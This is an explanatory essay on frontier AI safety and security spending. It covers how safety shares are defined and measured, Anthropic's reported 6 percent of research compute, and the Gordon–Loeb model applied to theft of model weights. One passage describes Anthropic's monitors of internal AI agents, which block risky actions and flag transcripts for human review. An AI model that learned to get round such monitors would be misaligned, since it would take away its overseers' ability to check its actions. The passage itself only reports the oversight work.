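# How much of frontier AI spending should go to safety and security

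## What counts as safety and security spending, and as a share of what

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the five with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI also counts companies with fewer resources whose models can compete with theirs, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. Each company divides its money between making models stronger, serving customers, and keeping models safe and secure, so spending more on one leaves less for the others. Two people who propose the same percentage for safety and security can mean very different sums, because they may count different work as safety and divide by different totals.

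Frontier AI developers spend much of their money on compute, the processing capacity needed to train, test and run their models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on it in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides a developer's compute into three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes those models less likely to cause harm. Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. All three compete for the same chips, so chip time used for safety research can't be used to serve customers or produce stronger models.

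### The numerator: which work counts

Safety and security work takes several forms. Alignment research looks for ways to make models do what their developers intend, and keep doing so as they grow more capable. Interpretability research, as Anthropic describes it, studies how large language models work internally. Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a model could, for example, help a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Run-time safeguards are classifiers and monitors that check a model while it is in use and can stop a harmful answer before it reaches the user. Security of model weights means protecting the numbers that make up a trained model from theft and sabotage, because a thief who copies them can run the model without safeguards.

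These activities draw on different budgets. Alignment research, interpretability and testing need researchers and research compute. Run-time safeguards operate alongside customer traffic, so their cost grows with the number of customers and hardly at all with the amount of research. Weight security mostly requires staff, hardware and inconvenient procedures, and little compute. Any large software company already pays for some of this protection to keep customer data and payroll safe, so an accountant has to decide whether to count that part in the total.

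*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers regularly disclose how they use their compute. In its example disclosure, 64 percent goes to capability research, 19 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to safeguard classifiers, and 4 percent to research with minimal effect on capability. Another 7 percent is idle, and 2 percent serves customer traffic that is later used in training. The company's safety share could be 4 percent, counting only the research with minimal effect on capability, or 8 percent, counting the classifiers too. Neither figure includes pay for guards, security engineers or researchers, because the disclosure covers only compute.

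A single project can also serve both safety and capability. For example, a team that studies why a model ignores instructions may find a training method that also makes the model better at long tasks. Such a gain in capability from safety research is called a capability spillover. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic also defined safety work narrowly for its published figure, 6 percent of AI research compute in one week of July 2026. The figure excludes work that advanced both safety and capability, as well as compute for Anthropic's safety classifiers, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Another company could include both and truthfully publish a larger number for the same work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities”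 for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for any definition to track real effects on capability perfectly.

### The denominator: a share of which total

A hypothetical company spends $40 billion in a year, with $30 billion going to compute and $10 billion to salaries, buildings and everything else. Of the compute spending, $18 billion is for research of every kind and $12 billion is for serving customers. This scale is realistic, since Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. If safety work takes 6 percent of the company's research compute, that is $1.08 billion, or 3.6 percent of all compute spending and 2.7 percent of all spending.

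Suppose the company also counts $0.6 billion of customer-side compute for run-time safeguards, $0.32 billion in pay for safety researchers, and $0.4 billion for security. These bring its safety and security spending to $2.4 billion, or 6 percent of total spending. "Six percent for safety" is now true of this company in two senses, one of which represents more than twice as much money as the other.

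| What the company counts (hypothetical) | Amount | Share of research compute ($18bn) | Share of all compute ($30bn) | Share of all spending ($40bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety research | $1.08bn | 6.0% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| The above and run-time safeguards | $1.68bn | – | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| The above, safety salaries and security | $2.40bn | – | – | 6.0% |

A dash means that part of the numerator is not included in the denominator. For instance, run-time safeguards use no research compute, so dividing their cost by research compute would give a ratio but not a share.

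The right total depends on the question. Research compute is the natural choice for asking how a company balances making models stronger against making them safer. Total compute also includes what is used to serve customers. Total spending allows comparison with a bank or a hospital, which has a security budget but no research compute. Outsiders can check compute more easily than most other things a developer reports. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's description of it as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But Anthropic conceded in the same disclosure, IT之家 reported, that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A compute share can therefore understate how much of a company's staff and attention goes to safety.

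Papers differ on whether "AI research and development" includes safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes safety and security research, while *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) lists safety research as a separate category. For the hypothetical company, safety compute is 6 percent of all research compute, or 6.4 percent of the research compute that doesn't go to safety. The gap widens as safety's share grows. If a company gives a third of its research compute to safety, the two figures are 33 percent and 50 percent.

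The share also depends on what counts as part of the company. Epoch AI separates the compute that a developer uses from the compute that it or its parent owns, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, while Google rents much of its own to other firms. The same safety research would be a far smaller share of Google's total than of Google DeepMind's. Customers can also use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, on chips that OpenAI does not control, and Epoch AI estimates that including those chips might raise OpenAI's compute by around 25 percent. An increase of that size would lower the hypothetical company's share from 3.6 percent to 2.9 percent, with no change in its safety work.

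### The marginal rule: an amount first, then a share

None of these percentages shows whether the company spends enough. To judge that, economists compare the cost of safety work with the expected loss it prevents. Expected loss is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the loss it would cause, so a 2 percent chance of losing $400 billion within the year is an expected loss of $8 billion. The company should increase safety spending until one more dollar would prevent only one dollar of expected loss. Even elaborate economic models of safety spending build on this marginal rule. In symbols, if the company spends *z* and the expected loss that remains is *L*(*z*), the best *z* minimizes *z* + *L*(*z*), which happens where −*L*′(*z*) = 1.

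The rule has a stopping point because safety spending has diminishing returns. A sensible company does the most effective safety work first, so each further dollar achieves less than the one before. Capability research also has diminishing returns in Gan's main scenario, where its pace grows with the square root of its compute. A company that halves that compute still keeps about 71 percent of its pace.

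Suppose the hypothetical company faces the $8 billion expected loss and can buy safety work in blocks of $500 million, each of which halves the remaining expected loss. The first block prevents $4 billion of expected loss, the second $2 billion, the third $1 billion and the fourth $500 million, exactly its cost. A fifth would prevent only $250 million, less than it costs, so the company should spend $2 billion and accept the remaining $500 million of expected loss. The $2 billion prevents $7.5 billion of expected loss, an average of $3.75 per dollar, but that average doesn't justify buying a fifth block.

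That calculation did not use the company's total spending. The rule gives an amount, $2 billion, which happens to be 5 percent of the company's $40 billion total. If the company took on more customers and its total spending grew to $80 billion, while the danger and the price of safety work stayed the same, the right amount would still be $2 billion, but the share would fall to 2.5 percent. If instead the danger doubled, to an expected loss of $16 billion, a fifth block would just pay for itself, and the right amount would rise by only a quarter, to $2.5 billion, or 6.25 percent of $40 billion.

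The share would still be 5 percent for a company twice the size if the expected loss and the price of each block both doubled along with total spending. The fourth block would then cost $1 billion and prevent $1 billion in expected losses. Anyone who uses the marginal rule to derive one percentage for all developers assumes something close to this.

The right amount also depends on whose losses count. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. If three quarters of the $8 billion would fall on people outside the company, and its managers ignore that externality, they will stop after the second block and spend $1 billion.

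So far the expected loss has covered a single year. For a catastrophe that can happen only once but at any time, economists use the hazard, which is the probability per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. A steady hazard of 1 percent a month gives a chance of about 11 percent over a year, slightly less than 12 because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months passed safely. Safety knowledge gained this month can lower the hazard in every later month, so Gan values early knowledge more than the same knowledge gained later. Applying the marginal rule therefore means crediting a dollar of safety research with the losses it prevents in all those later months.

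Capability spillovers affect both sides of that comparison. They give the company something to sell, which lowers the net cost of its safety research. They also bring stronger models sooner, so where danger rises with capability, as it does in Gan's model, the research reduces expected loss by less than it otherwise would.

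## What frontier developers spend on safety now

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that has measured its safety share and published the result. The 6 percent figure in the previous section comes from its post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026. The post also covers how much of the company's research its own model, Claude, performs and how closely the company monitors its AI agents. Before then, people outside the companies could not check how much went to safety research, according to Park's (2026) summary on a Korean forum for AI programmers, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

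### How Anthropic arrived at 6 percent

Anthropic used a classifier to categorize its AI research and development work from July 13 to July 20, 2026, and found that about 6 percent of the compute went to safety research. That figure depends on how the classifier separates safety research from other work. Park therefore writes that an outsider would need two things to verify it, the category definitions, published alongside the figure, and a rerun of the classifier on a random sample of the work.

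One week is also a short period to measure, because research compute rises and falls as large training runs start and finish. The safety share will be lower in a week with a large run than in a week without one, even if the safety work is the same. IT之家 reports that Anthropic treats its metrics as prototypes and expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

Anthropic gave a separate figure for AI-led research, where safety took about 12 percent of the compute, twice its overall share of 6 percent. AI-led research therefore cannot have used more than about half of all research compute, because its safety projects alone would then have exceeded 6 percent of the total. If it used a quarter, those projects would account for 3 of the 6 percentage points, and safety would get 4 percent of the remaining research compute.

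Anthropic calls the 6 percent conservative because it excludes safety classifiers and mixed research, which serves both safety and capability. Either omission could be large. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, safety classifiers use as much compute as all the research that has minimal effect on capability. There is no figure for mixed research, even an illustrative one. If mixed research used another 5 percent of Anthropic's research compute, the company could defend any safety share from 6 to 11 percent, depending on how much of that work it counted.

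Anthropic puts some of its safety effort into monitoring the AI agents that work inside the company. About 30,000 of them were active at once on its most-used internal platform, Park reports. One monitor checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. In August 2026 Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions and found that this monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so most serious go to a person. This monitoring takes a lot of computing but little staff time, and its cost grows with the number of agents. If Anthropic counts the monitors among its safety classifiers, the 6 percent includes none of that cost.

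Anthropic's other reason for caution is that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, which is plausible. A researcher can spend months studying the inner workings of a small model on a handful of chips, while a single training run uses many thousands. A company could have a fifth of its researchers working on safety and still report that safety used 6 percent of its research compute. But Anthropic's disclosure, as IT之家 and Park describe it, includes no count of safety staff, so outsiders can't tell how much the compute share understates the company's safety effort.

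The argument may also weaken with time. When AI agents do the research, compute supplies the labor, and safety takes a larger share of the AI-led work in Anthropic's own data. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, so it evidently thought that safety research could use a great deal of compute.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations about the same access as its internal risk teams. They could check the 6 percent figure, though the public might not see how. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had a similar limitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access for its study of how much AI speeds up research at the company. It could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of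 the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help its rivals move faster. A detailed breakdown of research compute could raise the same objection, since it would show competitors what the company is working on.

### What the share-offering documents add

Anthropic has also described its compute to investors. A company must file a document with the Securities and Exchange Commission covering its business, accounts and risks before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic's filing was public by October 27, 2026, when Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) linked to it.

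Gan reports that the filing describes Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company allocates among research, model development, serving customers and internal use. The description does not list safety as a use. Demand for compute has historically exceeded the company's supply, and Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips. In the short run, then, extra compute for safety has to come mostly from other uses.

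Gan concludes from the filing that paying customers account for at most 27 to 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending. That leaves at least 62 to 73 percent for everything else, which could include free users, the company's everyday use of Claude, and idle chips as well as research. These figures are Gan's interpretation of the accounts, and Anthropic has not endorsed them.

It matters for Gan's argument which end of the range is right. In Gan's model, if research's share is above 64 percent, extra safety compute should come from capability research, even if customers could use every chip that research eventually frees. Gan's introduction compares this threshold with only the 73 percent figure. At the other end of the range, the accounts show only that at least 62 percent went to something other than paying customers, which is just below the threshold. If some of that compute went to free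 users or sat idle, research's share would be even lower.

The filing also shows that common assumptions about compute fit a real company only loosely. In Gan's baseline, 45 percent of compute goes to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety. In Dean and Larsen's example, about 21 percent goes to customers, including traffic that later feeds into training. Gan's 45 percent is above the ceiling on the customer share that Gan finds in the filing, and Dean and Larsen's 21 percent is below it. Both splits are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any company.

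### The 6 percent in dollars

By You's estimate, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $40 billion a year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. If all of the 62 to 73 percent that did not go to paying customers went to research, research cost $25 billion to $29 billion a year, and a 6 percent safety share would be about $1.5 billion to $1.75 billion. If research took only half of all compute spending, as in Gan's baseline, the safety share would be $1.2 billion. It would fall below $1 billion only if research took less than about 42 percent.

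This rough calculation applies one July week's share to a whole quarter's spending, and takes the split between customers and other uses from accounts for a different period. It also assumes that a dollar of compute is equally productive wherever Anthropic uses it. Still, $1 billion to $2 billion a year seems reasonable for safety research compute under Anthropic's narrow definition. That is around 3 to 4 percent of the company's compute spending, and it excludes classifiers, mixed research, salaries and security.

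The same percentage would have meant far less money a few years ago. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and 6 percent of that would have been $26 million. Spending has since grown about fourfold a year, consistent with Gan's observation from the filing that it doubled roughly every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. A company whose spending grows that fast can quadruple its safety budget every year without raising the share that goes to safety. Under the marginal rule, whether the larger budget is enough depends on how much the expected loss has grown in the meantime.

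### The other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have published comparable figures for the share of compute, staff or money they devote to safety. Wheatley notes that Anthropic explained its methods in detail so that other developers could take the same measurements. Outside estimates cover how much compute these companies have, but not how much of it goes to safety. The table gives computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity.

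| Developer | Computing power, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Compute spending | Published safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million H100-equivalents | About $50bn planned for 2026 | None known |
| Google DeepMind | 1 to 2.5 million | No separate figure | None known |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Uncertain, probably not the largest | No separate figure | None known |
| Anthropic | Well behind OpenAI | Nearly $10bn in the third quarter of 2026 | About 6% of research compute, one week |
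| SpaceXAI | Probably fifth | No separate figure | None known |

OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If safety research uses between 1 and 10 percent of that compute, the company will spend between $500 million and $5 billion on compute for safety research. Public information doesn't narrow that range much.

Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind's computing power is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products. If DeepMind announced that 6 percent of its compute went to safety, that could mean anywhere from 60,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents. The same uncertainty affects Meta.

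Spending on staff is even harder to find. Epoch AI has broken down costs for Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the three AI companies with enough data. Its categories are research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with none for safety. For Anthropic, it could not separate staff costs from the rest. Its 2025 figures for Anthropic rely on company projections reported by The Information, which showed $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion loss before interest, tax and depreciation. Those projections imply costs of about $9.7 billion for the year, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute alone in the third quarter of 2026.

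Without staff figures, people have relied on estimates from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 16 people there still focused on the long-term risks of very capable AI, down from about 30. His figure is of little use as an estimate for 2026 because it covers one kind of safety work at one company, and OpenAI is much larger now.

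### Money from outside the companies

Governments and foundations also pay for safety research, on a much smaller scale. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to the task force that became its AI Security Institute. The US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American equivalent in 2024. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then the largest foundation in the field, announced in early 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months.

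These announced budgets cover different periods and are too old to serve as totals for 2026, but they give a sense of proportion. Together they come to less than $200 million, while Anthropic's safety research compute alone probably costs more than $1 billion a year. Only outside money can pay for researchers and testers who don't answer to the company whose models they study. But most of these groups could not pay for experiments as large as a frontier developer's, so they depend on the companies for access to both models and compute.

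### Published research and "100 to 1"

Published papers offer another way to measure safety's share of AI research. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used a classifier to estimate that about 2 percent of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave a range of 1 to 3 percent in the journal *Science* the same year. Both estimates count papers, so a short theoretical note counts as much as an experiment that used thousands of chips. They also cover all AI research, including work by the many university groups that have little to do with frontier models. Companies keep much of their best capability research secret, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their published research than of their research overall.

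People who think safety gets too little often say that capability outspends it by "100 to 1", which would mean a safety share of about 1 percent. The ratio doesn't seem to come from any single measurement. One early estimate that could support something like it came from Benjamin Hilton of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who wrote in 2022 that about $50 million had gone to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, against billions of dollars for making AI more capable. Hilton did not give a precise figure for capability spending, so the ratio could be 40 to 1 if it was $2 billion or 200 to 1 if it was $10 billion.

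Publication counts put the ratio of other AI research to safety research between about 32 to 1 and 99 to 1, so "100 to 1" fits only the lowest estimate of safety's share. It does not fit Anthropic's research compute, of which safety gets 6 percent. That is a ratio of about 16 to 1, and some of the other research also improves safety. Measured against all of the company's compute spending, the ratio is between 20 and 35 to 1.

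However, Anthropic may well be unusual. It presents itself as a company focused on safety, and a developer with a much lower share would have less reason to publish its figure. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so the ratio for the whole industry would remain unknown even if all five published complete figures. "100 to 1" could be roughly right for AI as a whole, or for some of Anthropic's competitors, but nobody has the data to show it.

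## The Gordon–Loeb model of how much a firm should spend on protection

Much of the economics of security spending starts from a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published in 2002. They applied the marginal rule to how much a firm should pay to protect a single set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. Their best-known result is that the firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss. The framework also fits the weights of an AI model, since *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow 2016) counts algorithms and intellectual property among the information the framework covers.

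### The firm's problem

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) describe a firm's information with three numbers. λ is the money the firm loses if someone breaches its security, *t* is the probability that someone tries, and *v*, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm adds no protection. The firm can lower the probability that an attempt succeeds but not *t*, so Gordon and Loeb combine λ and *t* into a single loss, *L* = λ*t*. Without new spending, the expected loss is *vL*.

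The firm then chooses an amount *z* to spend. The breach function *S*(*z*, *v*) gives the probability that an attempt still succeeds after that spending. The expected loss falls from *vL* to *S*(*z*, *v*)*L*, so the firm picks the *z* that maximizes

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*.

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about the breach function:

- Perfectly safe information stays safe at any level of spending: *S*(*z*, 0) = 0.
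- Without spending, the probability of a breach stays where it was: *S*(0, *v*) = *v*.
- Each extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough money brings the probability as close to zero as the firm likes, though never all the way. In calculus terms, *S* has a negative first derivative and a positive second derivative in *z*, both continuous, and tends to zero as *z* grows.

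The best amount, *z*\*, satisfies −*S*<sub>z</sub>(*z*\*, *v*)*L* = 1, where *S*<sub>z</sub> is the rate at which the breach probability changes with spending. This is the marginal rule again, with *S*(*z*, *v*)*L* as the remaining expected loss. If even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss, the firm should spend nothing.

The third assumption rules out fixed costs, because it implies that even a tiny outlay helps. Gordon and Loeb justify this by considering a firm that already has firewalls, access controls and some security staff, and is deciding how much to add. So *z*\* is added to the firm's existing security spending, and is not comparable to a company's whole security budget.

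### Two families of breach function

To get actual amounts, Gordon and Loeb needed specific functions. The first family is

*S* = *v* / (α*z* + 1)<sup>β</sup>, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1.

Larger values of α and β both mean that a dollar buys more protection. When β is 1, spending 1/α halves the probability of a breach. The next halving costs twice as much as the first, and the one after that costs twice as much again. The best amount is

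*z*\* = [(αβ*vL*)<sup>1/(β+1)</sup> − 1] / α,

or zero if αβ*vL* is 1 or less. In this family, more vulnerable information always deserves at least as much money.

The second family is *S* = *v*<sup>α*z*+1</sup>, with α > 0, and the best amount is

*z*\* = ln(−α*vL* ln *v*) / (−α ln *v*),

or zero if −α*vL* ln *v* is 1 or less. Here every halving costs the same, like the $500 million blocks that the hypothetical company bought in the first section. But the price of a halving depends on how vulnerable the information was to begin with. Spending 1/α squares the probability. That takes a vulnerability of 50 percent down to 25 percent, but it takes 95 percent down only to about 90 percent, and 5 percent to 0.25 percent. The same money removes 25 percentage points of risk in the middle of the range and about 5 at either end.

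This is why the most vulnerable asset need not get the most money. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a loss of $400,000 and α at 0.00001 per dollar, protection is worth buying only when the vulnerability is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. They also describe a firm that is quietly trying to sell one of its businesses. So many employees and outside contacts know about the sale that watching them all would be expensive and still not keep the secret. Similarly, a developer that had already given copies of its weights to many outside hosts might do better to protect its next model. In the first family, however, more vulnerable assets should get more money, so a firm needs to know which kind of risk it faces before it neglects its weakest point.

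### The 37 percent ceiling

Dividing the best amount by the expected loss *vL* gives the fraction of that loss worth spending. In the first family, the fraction can't exceed [β/(β + 1)]<sup>β+1</sup>, which is 25 percent when β is 1 and about 30 percent when β is 2. As β grows, this limit approaches 1/*e*, or 36.8 percent, where *e* is the base of natural logarithms. In the second family, the fraction is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* is −α*vL* ln *v*, and its maximum is also 1/*e*. Gordon and Loeb note that in most cases the best amount is well below the ceiling.

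The 37 percent figure is an upper limit, so a firm that always spends 37 percent of its expected loss will usually spend too much. It is also a fraction of the expected loss, which is much smaller than the value of the asset and has no fixed relation to the firm's budget. If a firm has a 2 percent chance of losing a $1 billion asset, its expected loss is $20 million and the ceiling is about $7.4 million.

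The ceiling also holds beyond these two families. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved it for every breach function that is log-convex in spending, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

The proof starts with *R*, the expected loss that remains when the firm spends the best amount, *z*\*. The last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected loss, so it removes a fraction 1/*R* of what remains. Log-convexity means that every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so the original expected loss was at least *R* × *e*<sup>z\*/R</sup>. Spending as a share of that original loss is therefore at most (*z*\*/*R*) × *e*<sup>−z\*/R</sup>, which is never larger than 1/*e* and equals 1/*e* when *z*\* equals *R*. A firm at this ceiling spends 37 percent of its original expected loss and still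 faces another 37 percent.

Lelarge also explains when to expect log-convexity. Suppose a firm can buy several independent protections, and an intruder has to get past all of them. Each one then multiplies the chance of a breach by some fraction. A sensible firm buys the best value first. If it can also buy part of a protection, the breach function is log-convex and the ceiling applies.

Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, credit the same condition to Baryshnikov, who reached it independently in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (2012). Lelarge's proof shows only that log-convexity is sufficient for the ceiling, though some later work describes it as necessary.

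### A worked example: theft of a model

Suppose a developer assumes that someone will try to steal the weights of its best model in the coming year, so *t* is 1. Without new protection, the attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, and a theft would cost the company $10 billion, so the expected loss is $2 billion. The breach function is from the first family, with β equal to 1 and α equal to 1 per $100 million, so the first $100 million of new protection halves the probability of theft.

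Then α*vL* is 20, and the best amount to spend is (√20 − 1) × $100 million, or about $347 million, which is 17 percent of the original $2 billion expected loss. This spending lowers the probability of theft from 20 percent to about 4.5 percent and the expected loss to $447 million. Protection and the remaining expected loss total $794 million, compared with $2 billion if the company spent nothing.

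The 37 percent ceiling would be $736 million. A company that treated the ceiling as a target would spend $389 million more than it should, and the extra money would prevent only about $208 million of expected loss. With β at 1, a tighter limit of 25 percent, or $500 million, applies.

If the developer's total budget is $20 billion, the $347 million in additional security spending is 1.7 percent of it.

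How much a firm should spend depends heavily on how well protection works, which is the input a developer is least likely to know. The table repeats the example, changing only the price of the first halving.

| Cost of halving the risk once | Best amount | Share of $2bn expected loss | Share of $20bn budget | Remaining probability of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25m | $199m | 9.9% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
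| $100m | $347m | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| $500m | $500m | 25.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| $1bn | $414m | 20.7% | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| $2bn | $0 | 0% | 0% | 20.0% |

As protection gets more expensive, the best amount to spend on it first rises and then falls to zero. A low share of the budget could therefore mean that a company has cheap and effective protection, or that protection is so expensive that the company buys little of it. The two companies would have very different chances of having their model weights stolen, but an outsider couldn't tell them apart from the spending figure alone.

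The choice of family also matters, but it affects the remaining risk more than the amount the company should spend. If every halving of the probability of theft cost $100 million, as in the second family, the company should spend about $379 million, only slightly more than before. The remaining probability of theft would be 1.4 percent, less than a third of the earlier figure.

### Functions that break the ceiling

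Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37 percent was a limit for every function that meets their three assumptions. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it is not. Willemson assumed that enough money can remove some threats completely, so in his function the probability of a breach is *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)<sup>k</sup> until spending reaches *b*, and zero from then on. When *k* is just above 2, the best amount to spend can come close to 50 percent of the expected loss.

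In the theft example, suppose complete protection costs $2 billion and *k* is about 2. The company should then spend about $1 billion, half of its expected loss, and accept a remaining 5 percent chance of theft. The ceiling does not hold here because later dollars remove a larger percentage of the remaining risk than earlier ones. The first $500 million removes about 44 percent of the risk, the second removes 56 percent of what is left, and a third would remove 75 percent of the remainder. Real defenses could plausibly behave this way where an intruder needs only one gap, because closing the last few gaps would then reduce the risk most.

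Strictly, this function breaks the third assumption, because the probability reaches zero. Willemson changed its tail so that the probability approaches zero without reaching it, which satisfies all the assumptions and keeps the 50 percent result. He also questioned the requirement that the second derivative be continuous, since diminishing returns don't depend on it. Without that requirement, *k* can fall to just above 1, and the best amount to spend can approach 100 percent of the expected loss.

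Kjell Hausken had found counterexamples earlier by departing further from the original assumptions. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, describe how he tried concave, linear and logistic breach functions as well as convex ones. In the logistic case, the first dollars do little to reduce the chance of a breach, later ones do more, and then returns diminish. A small security program may therefore be worthless even when a large one is well worth its cost. The firm's best level of spending can jump from zero to a large sum after a small change in vulnerability, and it can exceed 37 percent of the expected loss.

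Fixed costs have a similar effect, as Gordon and Loeb pointed out. If the developer in the example had to build a $600 million secure facility before any other protection worked, its total would be $947 million, or 47 percent of the expected loss. It should still go ahead, because the program would prevent about $1.55 billion in expected losses. This case seems realistic for AI developers, since protecting weights from a capable intruder may require separate buildings and specialized hardware, which a company can't buy in small increments.

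Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, accept that the 37 percent rule can fail when Lelarge's conditions do not hold. There is little evidence on whether real defenses meet those conditions. Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura found some support for the second family in Japanese data on email viruses, but Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considers that support weak. In his first paper he saw no reason to assume that either family describes any real threat. Nobody appears to have measured a breach function for the theft of model weights, and a developer would find it hard to do so because it sees few serious attempts and may not notice the successful ones. The 37 percent figure is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for ordinary security built in independent layers, but much less reliable for protecting a frontier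 model.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI developers

The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model makes one decision for one period. But security equipment, software and training last for several years, so money spent this year also lowers the risk next year. Krutilla and colleagues extended the model to cover this, using the first family. In their version, the firm builds up a stock of protection, and its yearly cost is depreciation plus the return the money could have earned elsewhere. That yearly cost still can't exceed 37 percent of the yearly expected loss, but with the rates they consider typical, the upper limit on the stock itself is between 0.7 and 2.8 times the yearly expected loss.

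In the theft example, with depreciation of 20 percent a year and a 10 percent return, the formula gives a stock of protection worth about $717 million, which costs $215 million a year. The remaining probability of theft is about 2.5 percent a year. Compared with the one-period version, the company gets better protection at a lower yearly cost because it doesn't have to replace everything annually, but its first-year bill is more than twice as large. A developer's spending would therefore look high while it was building its defenses and low once it had finished.

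Developers also don't know *L*. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities, and that very large losses are especially hard to estimate. For stolen weights, the loss depends on who takes them, how soon a newer model makes them obsolete, and whether customers or regulators hold the theft against the company. If the true expected loss could be anywhere from a tenth of the example's $2 billion to ten times that amount, the best amount to spend could be anywhere from $41 million to $1.3 billion, or 0.2 to 6.6 percent of the $20 billion budget. These figures cover only the company's own losses, not any harm a thief might do to other people with the weights.

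Uncertainty about the loss would not be a serious problem by itself if the company were risk-neutral, as Gordon and Loeb assume. Such a company cares only about the average loss, so it treats a 4.5 percent chance of losing $10 billion like a certain bill for $447 million. That is sensible for a large firm facing modest losses, but much less so when one theft could bankrupt the company. Gordon and Loeb exclude that case by capping the loss at some very large number and saying that their model is not meant for catastrophes. They add that a risk-averse firm should spend more. If the developer's managers counted the $10 billion loss double because the company might not survive it, the best amount to spend would rise from $347 million to $532 million. Managers cannot make this kind of adjustment for losses without a known upper limit.

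The assumption that most weakens the model in this example is that the attacker does not respond to the firm's defenses. In the original model, the attacker makes one attempt, however much the firm spends. Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who observes the defenses and keeps trying for as long as another attempt is worth its cost. The firm chooses its defenses first, knowing how the attacker will respond. If the chance of success per attempt is low enough, the attacker doesn't try at all. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to achieve this the price of deterrence.

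Suppose the weights are worth $2 billion to a thief, each attempt costs $20 million, and the 20 percent now refers to a single attempt. If the company added no protection, the thief would plan for about 14 attempts and have a 96 percent chance of success. If it spent the $347 million given by Gordon and Loeb's formula, the thief would plan for about 33 attempts and still have a 78 percent chance. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the company should instead spend enough to deter the thief, about $1.9 billion. That is 9.6 percent of the $20 billion budget instead of 1.7 percent, and nearly as much as the $2 billion expected loss from the simpler calculation.

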